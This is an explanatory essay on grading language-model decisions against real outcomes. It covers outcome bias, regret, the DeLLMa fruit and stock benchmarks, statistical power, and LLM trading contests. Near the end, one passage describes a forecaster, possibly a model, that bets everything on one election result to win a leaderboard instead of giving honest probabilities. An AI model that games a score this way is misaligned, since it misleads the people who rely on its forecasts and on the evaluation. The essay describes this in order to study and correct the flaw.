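# Scoring language-model decisions against what actually happened, and the problem of ground truth in decision benchmarks

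## Decisions, outcomes and what a benchmark can grade

A decision benchmark is a set of test problems in which a language model must choose an action under uncertainty, such as which crop a farmer should plant next spring, which share to buy or which treatment to give. Benchmark designers often use past cases, where the outcome is already known, and score the model's choice against that outcome. This has the advantage of basing the answer key on events instead of someone's opinion, but an outcome depends on luck as well as on the quality of the choice.

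This matters because people now turn to language models for advice of this kind. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists business, engineering and medicine among the fields exploring the models as decision support tools. People have to act on advice before they learn the outcome, and often they can act only once. They need a recommendation that makes good use of the available information, given their goals. A test that confuses lucky recommendations with good ones could lead a farmer or a hospital to choose the wrong model.

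### The parts of a decision problem

Liu and colleagues adapt to language models the standard way of describing such problems in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. The *actions* are the available options. A *state*, written θ, is a fact that the decision maker does not know at the time and that affects how good each action is. *Beliefs* are the probabilities π(θ) that the decision maker gives to the possible states, given the available information. *Utility*, U(θ,a), is a number for how good action a is in state θ for the person whose decision it is.

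The *expected utility* of an action is its average utility over the states, with each state weighted by its probability:

U(a) = Σ π(θ) U(θ,a)

Under the usual standard of rational choice, the decision maker takes the action for which this sum is largest.

Suppose a farmer can plant maize or sorghum, and the only unknown that matters is whether a drought will come. Based on the best available evidence, the chance of drought is 20%. Maize does very well in normal rain but badly in a drought, while sorghum earns less but tolerates dry soil. Let utility be profit in thousands of dollars.

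| Action | Normal rain (80%) | Drought (20%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 100 | 20 | 84 |
| Sorghum | 60 | 50 | 58 |

Maize is the better choice by a wide margin, but that depends on the farmer's utilities. If a profit of 20 would mean losing the farm to the bank, the farmer might assign it a utility of −200. The expected utility of maize would then fall to 40, and sorghum would become the better choice even though the weather forecast and profits are the same.

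The first farmer, who cares only about average profit, plants maize, and the drought comes. Maize earns 20, while sorghum would have earned 50. The better choice had the worse outcome, and the farmer had no way of knowing that it would.

### Two kinds of regret

*Regret* is the utility that a choice loses compared with some reference choice. In the farmer's case, which crop has the lower regret depends on the reference. The *best action in hindsight* is the one with the highest realised utility, which in the drought year is sorghum. Against that reference, planting maize has a regret of 50 − 20 = 30 and planting sorghum has none. If the reference is instead the action with the highest expected utility, and regret is the gap in expected utility, maize has a regret of zero and sorghum a regret of 84 − 58 = 26.

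The same distinction arises in research on repeated choice. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) separates the best option in hindsight from the best option "in foresight", which is the one you would pick if you knew only the odds. Shortfall against the first is usually called regret, and shortfall against the second pseudo-regret.

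The distinction matters even when all the options are equally good. Suppose each of ten options loses half the time, independently of the others. Over 100 rounds, every way of choosing loses 50 times on average, so nobody can choose well or badly. Yet the luckiest option will typically have lost only about 42 times. Measured against that option, every chooser has an average regret of about eight losses, and adding options increases it. Pseudo-regret is correctly zero. A second textbook, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), uses equal options like these to explain why the best option in expectation is the more reasonable reference.

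Averaged over the possible states, hindsight regret still ranks actions as expected utility does, though in any single year it may not. Before the season starts, maize has an expected hindsight regret of 0.2 × 30 = 6, because only a drought would make it the wrong crop. Sorghum has an expected regret of 0.8 × 40 = 32. The difference of 26 equals the gap in expected utility. The remaining 6 is the value of knowing the weather perfectly in advance, and no adviser without that knowledge can get below it. The ranking holds for regret measured in utility, but not in general for a count of how often a choice matched the best action in hindsight.

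### Beliefs, choices and results

Expected utility depends on beliefs and utilities, and a decision can go wrong in either the beliefs or the step from beliefs to action. Three advisers in the drought year can serve as an example, assuming that 20% was the right probability given everything anyone could have known.

| Adviser | Stated chance of drought | Recommendation | Best action given that belief | Realised utility |
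|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | Maize | Maize | 20 |
| B | 60% | Sorghum | Sorghum | 50 |
| C | 20% | Sorghum | Maize | 50 |

Sorghum has the higher expected utility only if the chance of drought is above four in seven, or about 57%. Adviser B overestimated the chance of drought but reasoned correctly from that estimate. Adviser C had the right probability but failed to act on it. Someone who grades only results will rank B and C equally and put both ahead of A, the only adviser who made no error.

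A benchmark might therefore grade the beliefs, the choice given the beliefs, or the result. To grade beliefs, it needs *probability forecasts*, in which the model states how likely an event is as a number between 0 and 1. The most common measure is the *Brier score*, which goes back to *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). It is the mean squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster gets the best score on average by stating the true probability.

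*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain, it rains on about a fifth of those days. A forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day is also calibrated, but those forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet.

Scoring beliefs instead of results does not remove luck. In the drought year, adviser A's forecast of 0.2 earns a Brier score of (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, while B's worse forecast of 0.6 earns a much better score of 0.16. The scores reliably rank A ahead of B only when averaged over many years of the same forecasts. With droughts in one year out of five, A would average 0.16 and B 0.32.

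Grading the middle item, the choice given the beliefs, doesn't require knowing the outcome. It does require the model's beliefs and a set of utilities. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) obtained both for GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all now older models. The researchers gave each model medical cases. In one prompt the model stated the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate prompt it chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers then inferred the relative penalties for a missed case, a false alarm and a deferral that would best explain the choices. Finally, they counted how often the model's choice matched the one implied by those penalties and its stated probability.

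Agreement ranged from 61% of cases for Llama to 82% for GPT-5 at its minimal setting. When the researchers put the model's own earlier probability into the prompt, agreement ranged from 85% to 100%. Something like adviser C's failure therefore seems to be common, with a model giving a probability when asked but not choosing in line with it. The agreement figures are probably somewhat high, since the researchers fitted the costs to the same choices they then checked.

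A model that is consistent in this way and forecasts well can also still give bad advice if it weighs a missed cancer against a needless biopsy differently from the patient. Yamin and colleagues tested whether models would follow instructions about how to weigh errors. The weights implied by the models' choices usually moved towards the instructed ones, but in a minority of settings they moved away. For GPT-5, this happened in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning effort and 25% with minimal effort.

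### Outcome bias, and what outcomes can still tell

Decision analysts have long held that a decision is a bet and should be judged by its stakes and odds, not by its outcome. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), the psychologist Jonathan Baron and the decision scientist John Hershey tested whether other people judge decisions this way, in five experiments with students at the University of Pennsylvania. The participants knew everything relevant that the decision maker had known, so they had no good reason to consider the outcome.

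In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all matched cases, ratings were 0.70 points higher after a success. Seven of the eight students who were asked afterwards said outcomes should not count, but the ratings of those seven still showed the effect.

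In medical stories, it can be unclear what a doctor might have known, so the third experiment used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. A man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the choice of the gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Their ratings depended on the gamble's outcome even when he turned it down. They rated the choice of the certain $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

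The fifth experiment paired the better decision with the worse outcome. A fellow student draws a card from a "mystery deck" with an unknown share of red cards, then switches to an ordinary deck for a second draw. A red card wins $20 for both students. Switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, because a black card suggests that the mystery deck is a poor one. Yet after two wins, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let this student decide for them and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

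Baron and Hershey called the effect *outcome bias*. It differs from hindsight bias, in which people who know what happened overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Outcome bias occurs even when people are told the probability.

The original samples were small, but the main finding has held up. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) presented the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. Among the few dozen participants who said that outcomes should not count, the gap persisted, with averages of 1.71 and 0.96. Most of the others thought that outcomes should count, so the effect looks more like a view that many people hold than a slip.

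A scoring program can apply the same rule. Each problem in a benchmark has a *label*, the answer that the benchmark treats as correct. If the label is the best action in hindsight, the benchmark marks the bypass decision right when the patient lives and wrong when he dies.

There is a reasonable case for considering outcomes, and Baron and Hershey make part of it themselves. An evaluator seldom knows everything the decision maker knew, so a good result may be a sign that the decision maker knew something the evaluator did not. This applies to language models too, since a model may use facts from its training that are not in the prompt. When similar decisions recur, their outcomes can also be used to estimate the odds.

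Hershey and Baron argued in 1992 that research on judgement by outcomes had failed to show that it was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of concluding from "if A, then B" and "B" that A must be true. Here, the fallacy is to conclude that a decision was good because it turned out well and good decisions tend to turn out well. A good outcome is still some evidence of a good decision, and its strength depends on how much more often good decisions turn out well than bad ones do.

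Suppose a good adviser's recommendations turn out well 60% of the time and a poor adviser's 50%, and an adviser is equally likely to be either. One success raises the probability that the adviser is good from 50% to only about 55%. Sixty successes in 100 independent decisions raise it to about 88%.

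## How a benchmark turns an outcome into the correct answer

The designers of a benchmark have to construct a correct answer from an outcome such as a past harvest or a month of share prices. They decide which result counts, how to turn it into a utility, which options to compare and how to treat a choice that came close. These decisions are easy to examine in the two tests that Liu and colleagues built for DeLLMa, a procedure for getting better decisions out of a language model, because the tests use little data and much of it is public. Liu and colleagues first described DeLLMa in 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The models they used, mainly GPT-4, are now long out of date.

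### Seven fruits and seven shares

In the agriculture problems, a farmer in California asks which fruit to plant next year on ten acres. The prompt summarises a market report that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) published in September 2021 and gives the current yield and price of each fruit on offer. The options are drawn from seven fruits: apple, avocado, grape, grapefruit, lemon, peach and pear. Liu and colleagues defined the utility of planting a fruit as its price times its yield in the following year. The label is the fruit on offer with the highest utility, so it is the best choice in hindsight.

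In the stock problems, an investor puts $10,000 into one stock or fund on 1 December 2023 and sells it on 29 December. The seven choices are AMD, Disney, GameStop, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Nvidia and SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. The prompt gives 24 monthly prices for each, and the correct answer is the one with the highest return over the four weeks.

Each test has 120 problems. The main score is *accuracy* by exact match, the proportion of problems in which the model picks the fruit or stock labelled as correct. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues also report *normalised utility*, the realised utility of the chosen action divided by that of the best action.

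DeLLMa's own procedure is instead designed to find the action with the highest expected utility. The language model first lists factors that could affect the result, such as the weather or the price of apples, with a few plausible values for each. It rates how likely each value is on a six-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a program converts the ratings into probabilities. The program then draws possible futures from those probabilities and pairs each future with each action. The model ranks these pairs in batches of 32, from most to least desirable.

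To get from rankings to utilities, the program fits a Bradley–Terry model, a standard tool for analysing comparisons. It assumes that pair i beats pair j with probability

e^(uᵢ) / (e^(uᵢ) + e^(uⱼ))

and finds the utilities u that best fit the rankings. Finally, the program averages the utilities of each action over the sampled futures and recommends the action with the highest average.

Liu and colleagues call that recommendation "Bayes-optimal" and call the label the "ground-truth optimal action". The two can differ even if every step of the procedure goes perfectly, as with maize in the drought year.

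At its best settings, DeLLMa with GPT-4 matched the label in 73.3% of the fruit problems and 64.2% of the stock problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, matched it in 33.3% and 35.0% when given only the plain question.

### One ranking behind 120 labels

Liu and colleagues made the fruit problems by listing every combination of two or more of the seven fruits. The 120 combinations are 21 pairs, 35 sets of three, 35 of four, 21 of five, 7 of six and one of all seven. All the problems concern the same year, so a single ranking of seven revenue figures determines every label.

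The stock problems appear to have the same structure. There are again 120, in varying sizes, all with the same buying and selling dates. On the project's web page, Liu and colleagues describe the options as combinations of seven stocks.

Most of the fruit ranking can be rebuilt from the yields and prices in USDA's *Pacific Region Noncitrus Fruit & Nut* (2023) and *Citrus Fruits 2022 Summary* (2022).

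| Fruit | Revenue per acre, 2021 | Revenue per acre, 2022 | Problems in which it is the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peach | $10,302 | $11,479 | 63 |
| Pear | $8,814 | $10,944 | 31 |
| Avocado | $6,974 | $10,414 | 15 |
| Lemon | $9,972 | $7,516 | 7 |
| Grape | $6,283 | $6,650 | 3 |
| Apple | $4,636 | $5,406 | 1 |
| Grapefruit | $11,119 | $5,645 | 0 |

The last two rows look out of order, which affects only one label. Liu and colleagues give apple as the correct answer against grapefruit, although these figures put grapefruit $239 ahead. They probably used a later revision of the citrus data, since USDA marked its grapefruit estimate as preliminary and the 2021 grapefruit yield in their prompt also differs from the one in this summary.

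The counts in the last column follow from the ranking alone. Peach is the label in every set that contains it, which is 63 of the 120. Pear is the label in the 31 sets that contain pear but not peach, and so on down the list.

A model that picked at random from the options offered would be right in half of the pairs, a third of the sets of three, and so on, for an average of 36.4 problems, or 30.4%. Someone who knows only that peach will come first, and guesses whenever it is missing, would get all 63 peach problems right and an average of 19.3 of the other 57, for an average score of 68.6%. Someone who knows only which of the seven shares will do best would average the same score on the stock problems. DeLLMa scored lower than 68.6% on the stock problems and less than six problems higher on the fruit problems.

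The same person would score far lower with a different favourite. Someone who always picks pear when it is available, and guesses otherwise, scores 41.9%, while someone who does the same with grapefruit scores 16.1%. The choice of favourite fruit alone can therefore change the score by more than 50 percentage points.

The test's 120 problems are related, so luck does not even out as it would across 120 unrelated ones. Random guesses on unrelated problems of these sizes would almost never reach 68.6%. But someone who ranks the seven fruits at random and uses that ranking throughout has a one-in-seven chance of putting peach first, and would then average 68.6%. Correlated outcomes like these are a general problem in scoring decisions by results.

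The same structure makes low scores hard to interpret. One simple rule is to plant whatever earns the most per acre this year. In 2021 that was grapefruit, but the price of California grapefruit on the tree then fell from $24.32 to $12.38 a box. The rule picks grapefruit in all 63 problems that offer it and is marked wrong every time. Overall, it gets 45 problems (37.5%) right, and on sets of six or seven fruits it does worse than chance.

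Liu and colleagues were surprised that ordinary prompting often did worse than random guessing on the larger sets. They suggest that the models followed the tone of the market report without accounting for how conditions might change. That may be part of it, but any method that tended to choose grapefruit would have had the same problem. Similarly, o1-preview's score of 33.3% is close to chance but does not show that it was choosing at random.

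Liu and colleagues print three fruit problems that GPT-4 got wrong with a plain prompt and right with DeLLMa. In two of them, GPT-4 multiplied this year's price by this year's yield and took the larger result, choosing grapefruit over apple and lemon over pear. In the third, it chose grapes over avocados on the grounds that grapes' higher yield made them more profitable per acre, but the figures in its prompt give $6,283 for grapes and $6,974 for avocados. That was an arithmetic error regardless of what happened in 2022. Exact match scores it the same as the grapefruit choice, which looks more like a reasonable bet that lost, since grapefruit was earning more than twice as much as apples.

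DeLLMa chose the correct answer in the apple problem, but its printed explanation does not predict the fall in grapefruit prices that made apples the correct answer. In its top-ranked scenario for planting apples, the price and yield of grapefruit both go up. The price of apples would then have to rise by about 140% before apples earned as much as grapefruit.

### What the forecasts contributed

A good decision under uncertainty should depend on good beliefs. Liu and colleagues ran an experiment relevant to whether this score depends on them. They replaced the model's forecasts with uniform ones, in which every value of a factor is equally likely, and kept the rest of the procedure. To reduce cost, they sampled 16 futures per action instead of 64.

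| Model | Own forecasts | Uniform forecasts | Difference in problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.0% | 58.3% | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 47.5% | 45.8% | 2 |
| Claude 3 | 40.8% | 32.5% | 10 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that DeLLMa is robust to poor forecasts when it runs on GPT-4 or Gemini. Put differently, GPT-4 could get nearly the same score without any of its probability estimates.

One likely reason is that the forecasts contained little information. Liu and colleagues also compared the forecasts with what happened, using the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a forecaster for giving a low probability to the value that occurred. GPT-4 scored 1.11, Gemini 1.09 and Claude 1.20 (lower is better). The agriculture prompt calls for three values per factor, and a forecaster who gives each a probability of one third scores ln 3, or about 1.10, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.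 GPT-4's forecasts were therefore about as good as uniform ones. They were still fairly well calibrated, consistent with the earlier point that calibrated forecasts can be uninformative.

The verbal scale brings the forecast probabilities even closer together. Conference slides by Liu and colleagues show that the program scores "very likely" as 6 and "very unlikely" as 1, then divides each score by the total. GPT-4 rated continued drought "very likely", a mild improvement "somewhat likely" and a significant improvement "unlikely". If the scale is evenly spaced, these ratings become probabilities of 50%, 33% and 17%.

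Claude's forecasts scored worse than uniform ones on the log-likelihood measure, yet it got ten fewer problems right when uniform forecasts replaced its own. Because so many labels depend on one ranking, this could easily be chance.

The experiment may also have left some of the model's beliefs in place. When the model ranks pairs of futures and actions, it sees the market report again, along with a list of how likely each value is. In the apple problem, the model ranked one scenario first partly because continued drought was "very likely". Utilities are meant to be separate from the odds, but DeLLMa's rankings mix the two, so removing the forecasts from one step does not remove them from the whole procedure. Accuracy on the fruit problems is therefore probably weak evidence of how well a model judges the odds.

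### The choices inside a label

The farmer in the prompt wants to "maximize my profit", but the label is based on revenue. Peaches bring in $535 an acre more than pears, so if they cost $600 an acre more to grow and pick, pear would be the correct answer in the 32 problems that offer both. Costs are also treated unevenly, because the prompt gives citrus prices "on tree", which USDA defines as the price at the packinghouse door minus picking and hauling. Using the packinghouse-door price would raise lemon revenue from $7,516 to $10,591 an acre, above avocado, and change eight labels.

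The time horizon matters even more, because fruit trees and vines take years to produce a proper crop. USDA lists its yields alongside "bearing acreage", the land with plants old enough to produce. The label therefore describes what an established orchard earned in 2022, while the farmer is asking what to plant. Someone who planted any of the seven after reading the September 2021 report would have had little or nothing to sell the next year. An orchard may then stand for decades, and one year's revenue is a poor guide to the next year's. If the labels came from 2021 revenue instead of 2022 revenue, 75 of the 120 would be different.

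A real farmer in September 2021 probably did not have all the figures in the prompt, because USDA's *Pacific Region Noncitrus Fruit & Nut* (2022), which contains the 2021 yields and prices, came out in May 2022. Keeping later information out of a test on past decisions is a separate problem.

Four weeks is an arbitrary period for comparing shares. The prompt for one problem lists monthly prices for AMD and GameStop from December 2021 to November 2023. AMD did better than GameStop in 16 of the 23 month-to-month changes and worse in the other seven. The same comparison in a different month could easily have the opposite label.

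GPT-4 recommended AMD in that problem, partly on the grounds that its price had risen between November and December of the previous year. But the prices in its answer fell from $69.61 to $68.09. If AMD went on to beat GameStop, exact-match scoring would still give this answer full marks.

A hindsight label does not reflect attitudes to risk. Once the results are known, a cautious farmer and a bold one both prefer the crop that earned more, so they get the same label. The two farmers in the maize and sorghum example should plant different crops, but the label would be maize for both in a normal year and sorghum for both in a dry one.

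Exact match can even favor a riskier choice with a lower average return. Suppose a fund gains 1% every month, while each of six shares gains or loses roughly 10% with equal probability, independently of the others. The fund has the highest average return, but it is the best of the seven only when all six shares fall, which happens in one month out of 64. Each share comes first in about 16% of months. To maximize accuracy, a model would always have to recommend one of the shares, even to an investor who cared only about average return.

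Many investors and farmers spread their risk, but the two tests do not allow this, and Liu and colleagues leave mixed portfolios to future work. Adding mixtures as options would not help while the label is the best action in hindsight. The return on a mixture is an average of the returns on its parts, so it cannot be higher than the return on the best part, and the correct answer would still be to put everything into the single best performer.

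The correct answer also depends on which options are listed and how broadly each is defined. California strawberries earned $63,720 an acre in 2022 and even more in 2021. They appear in GPT-4's summary of the market report but are not among the seven fruits. Adding them would produce 247 problems. Strawberries would be the correct answer in 127 of these, and anyone could work that out from the current prices.

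"Grape" covers three different crops. In 2022 table grapes earned about $12,800 an acre, wine grapes $6,300 and raisin grapes $2,900. A farmer who chose table grapes would have beaten the average for peaches, but the benchmark would mark the recommendation wrong.

### Near misses and expensive mistakes

Exact match scores a decision zero whether it is slightly worse or much worse than the best one. For example, a farmer who plants pears instead of peaches loses 5% of the best possible revenue, while one who plants apples loses 53%.

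Over a whole test, this can rank advisers in the wrong order. Suppose adviser D gets the 2022 ranking right except that it puts pear above peach, and adviser E gets it right except that it puts pear last.

| Adviser | Problems right | Accuracy | Normalised utility | Average loss per acre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (pear above peach) | 88 | 73.3% | 98.8% | $143 |
| E (pear last) | 89 | 74.2% | 94.7% | $577 |

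E gets one more problem right than D but loses four times as much money. Each of D's mistakes loses the same small amount, while E sometimes recommends apples or grapefruit when pears would have earned about twice as much. D's accuracy happens to equal DeLLMa's 73.3%, but nothing suggests that DeLLMa made the same mistake.

Normalised utility ranks D and E correctly, and Liu and colleagues were right to report it. On the fruit problems, the two full versions of DeLLMa scored higher on this measure than the ordinary prompting methods for every set size, so that result does not depend on exact match. The scores still need careful reading, because even the worst fruit earns almost half as much as the best, and picking fruits at random would therefore average about 77%.

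The ratio also depends on where zero is. If every fruit cost $5,000 an acre to grow, choosing pear over peach would still lose $535, but normalised utility would fall from 95% to 92%. The effect can be much larger with shares. If the best share gains 20% and the chosen one gains 2%, the choice achieves 85% of the best result when measured by the investment's final value, but 10% when measured by the gain. Regret in dollars avoids this problem because adding the same amount to every option leaves the differences unchanged.

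### The case for real data and visible steps

Liu and colleagues had good reasons for building the tests this way. They were interested in single, expensive decisions with many sources of uncertainty, and invented problems could easily have left out much of what makes such decisions hard. A model has to read a market report for the fruit problems and tables of prices for the stock problems. Real outcomes also gave them labels that did not depend on their own opinion of the right answer, although the formula they used to produce the labels did.

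The DeLLMa paper also argues that people can audit its method, because a user can look at the factors, probabilities and rankings and see where a recommendation came from. The apple problem supports this, since the weakness in the reasoning is visible only because the procedure writes the reasoning down.

To check one of these steps, Liu and colleagues compared their own preferences with the models' when choosing between pairs of futures and actions. They agreed with GPT-4 70.4% of the time and with each other 77.5% of the time. This is a useful check on the utilities that doesn't depend on what happened in 2022, although the judges had designed the method themselves. They also warned that using such a system without further safeguards could lead to large financial losses, and advised extensive field tests first.

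Some later work focuses on the steps of a decision rather than its result. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DecisionFlow* that decisions in fields such as healthcare and finance need transparent reasoning as well as accurate outcomes, and they have models set out the actions, their attributes and the constraints. *LAMDA* has language models draw influence diagrams, which show how the decisions, uncertainties and values in a problem are connected, and which can be right or wrong before the outcome is known. It also introduces a new dataset of typical decision problems.

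*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also uses market results to score language-model agents, but it tests whether they can trade shares profitably rather than whether they can name the single best one. Profit reflects the size of a mistake, which exact match ignores. But it also depends on what the market did during the months of the test, so an agent that trades recklessly can still score well.

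## Separating good decisions from good luck

Suppose one investment adviser beats another by an average of 1% of the portfolio a month, a large advantage worth almost 13% a year. If the monthly gap between their results has a standard deviation of 10%, the better adviser comes out ahead in only about 54% of months. Someone who had no idea which adviser was better, and then saw one month's results, should therefore be only 54% confident that the winner is the better adviser.

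### How many decisions a comparison needs

To compare two advisers, take the difference in their realised utility on each decision. Let δ be the long-run average of these differences and σ their standard deviation. If the decisions are independent, the average difference over n decisions will typically miss δ by about σ/√n, the *standard error*.

A common rule is to declare a winner only when the observed average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Two equally good advisers would then produce a false winner 5% of the time, which is what 5% significance means. The test should also have a good chance of finding a real difference. For an 80% chance (80% power), δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, because a normally distributed quantity has an 80% chance of landing above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its average. So δ must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard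 errors:

δ = 2.8σ/√n, and therefore n ≈ (2.8σ/δ)²

For the two investment advisers, this gives (2.8 × 10 / 1)² = 784 months, or more than 65 years. If the better adviser's advantage were half as large, it would take four times as long.

Other decisions need far less data. In the drought example, always planting maize earns $40,000 more than always planting sorghum in a normal year and $30,000 less in a drought. The advantage averages $26,000 with a standard deviation of $28,000, so about nine independent seasons would be enough to tell the two policies apart, though the formula is only rough for such small numbers. If one adviser's recommendations turn out well 60% of the time and another's 50%, it takes about 384 decisions by each to tell them apart.

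Benchmark designers can reduce σ by giving both models the same cases. Suppose each adviser's monthly returns have a standard deviation of 10%, but the two advisers' returns have a correlation of 0.9 because they hold similar portfolios. The standard deviation of the gap between their returns falls to about 4.5%, and the number of months needed falls from 784 to 157.

The formula applies to two advisers picked in advance. A leaderboard of 21 models contains 210 pairs, and if all 21 were equally good, about ten pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level by chance.

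### Many questions, one election

The formula also assumes independent decisions. If the score differences on any two decisions have a correlation of ρ, then n decisions carry only as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The 120 DeLLMa fruit problems, whose labels all follow from one ordering of seven fruits, are an extreme case.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a forecaster in September 2024 who has to answer questions about 2025, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election that November. An honest forecaster estimates the probability of each event under either winner and averages the two. A forecaster who mainly wants to finish first does better to pick a winner and answer every question as if that candidate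 were certain to win.

Paleka and colleagues reduce the problem to coin flips. A hidden flip of a fair coin determines whether a long series of other flips will land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. Each forecaster states a probability of heads and is scored by the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Forecast for every flip | Score if heads are likelier | Score if tails are likelier | Average |
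|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 heads | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/3 heads | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 heads | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The third forecaster, the honest one, has the best average but always comes second in a long series. Adding more flips doesn't change this. The correlation here is 1/9, so when comparing the honest forecaster with either of the others, 100 flips give about as much information as eight independent ones, and no number of flips gives more than nine independent ones would.

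This can distort a leaderboard even if nobody is trying to game it. Some models will lean towards one election result and some towards the other, perhaps for no good reason. The models that leaned towards the actual result will rank highest, and their scores will overstate how well they will do next time. Paleka and colleagues call this a winner's curse.

People sometimes bet this way on purpose. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who chose answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. They say it is unclear whether current language models do this, because the models' forecasts are not very consistent with one another. A model that assumes a Republican win in one answer and a Democratic win in the next accidentally spreads its bets across both outcomes.

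One proposed remedy is to test forecasters over several separate periods. Each period needs its own starting date and its own questions, so that the result of the 2024 election is still unknown in only one of them. In the coin example, a forecaster who bets on the hidden coin beats the honest one half the time in a single period. Over four periods, the bettor would have to guess right all four times, a one-in-sixteen chance. But on a leaderboard with 16 such bettors guessing independently, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one beat the honest forecaster.

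Their other main remedy comes from finance, where investors adjust returns for risk. The most common measure is the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of returns, so it penalises strategies whose returns vary widely. But a fund that bets on the right election result may then rise steadily for a year and have an excellent Sharpe ratio for that year. The risk that the bet could have failed shows up only when the test includes other elections, so separate test periods are still needed even when returns are adjusted for risk.

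Writing more questions would help too, if they depended on different events. Paleka and colleagues point out that this has limits, since an event like the COVID-19 pandemic affects almost every question about the real world.

### Contests between models

Since 2025, several groups have had models compete at trading or running a business. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* introduced Alpha Arena, a contest to test whether a language model could trade systematically with minimal guidance. Six models started with $10,000 each and traded cryptocurrency under the same prompts. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models choose a daily mix of 15 US shares and cash as the market moved. STOCKBENCH (Chen and colleagues) uses past data on 20 large US companies. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models $500 and a simulated vending-machine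 business. The models tested in all four are now old.

| Contest | Length | Decisions | Runs per model | Range of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season | Just over two weeks | 38 trades by Claude, 238 by Gemini | 1 | −63% to +22% |
| LiveTradeBench, US shares | 50 trading days | One portfolio a day | One result reported | +1.8% to +6.3% |
| STOCKBENCH | 82 trading days | One round of orders a day | 3 | −2.8% to +2.5% |
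| Vending-Bench | Up to 2,000 messages | Orders, prices and restocking throughout | 5 | $274 to $2,218 average net worth |

Of the three trading contests, Alpha Arena had the widest spread of results and probably the weakest evidence. It ended on 3 November 2025, and Protos reported it under the headline *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. Qwen3 Max came first and DeepSeek second, and the other four models lost money. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* puts Grok fourth and Gemini fifth, while ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reverses that order, perhaps because the two outlets took their figures at different times. Gemini's 238 trades amount to fewer than 238 independent decisions, because cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together.

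A follow-up contest ended on 3 December 2025. According to the website Aigazine, an early version of Grok 4.20 won it, while Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek, the top two in November, each had about $5,950 of their $10,000 left soon afterwards. The top places in November didn't predict the results in December, though two contests are too few to show how good these models were.

Two weeks of trading can still reveal some mistakes. Nof1 reported that trading costs dominated the early results because the models traded too often for small gains. Fees vary little from trade to trade, so σ is small compared with δ, and it doesn't take many trades to see that a model is wasting money on them.

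Yu and colleagues publish no error bars, but they give the volatility of each model's returns, which allows a rough test. In US shares, GPT-4.1 finished first, 4.5 percentage points ahead of a version of Qwen3 in last place. If their daily returns had a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for two mixes of the same 15 shares, the gap would be about 2.2 standard errors. That would be significant for two models picked in advance, but the largest gap among 21 models has to reach about 3.6 standard errors to be significant, which would require a correlation above roughly 0.97.

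The same models also traded on a prediction market, where GPT-4.1 lost 34%. The models' Sharpe ratios in the two markets were almost uncorrelated. Yu and colleagues conclude that each market needs its own strategy, which may be right, but Sharpe ratios produced mostly by luck would be uncorrelated too. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports another live contest in which no model or trading system was consistently ahead across shares and cryptocurrencies.

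Yu and colleagues also checked whether the models were guessing at random, by recalculating returns as if each model had kept using its portfolio from several days earlier. If timing mattered, the old portfolios should do worse. On the prediction market, they lowered returns by about 2 percentage points. In shares, a two-day delay raised the average return by 0.03%, so there is little sign that the daily decisions improved returns there.

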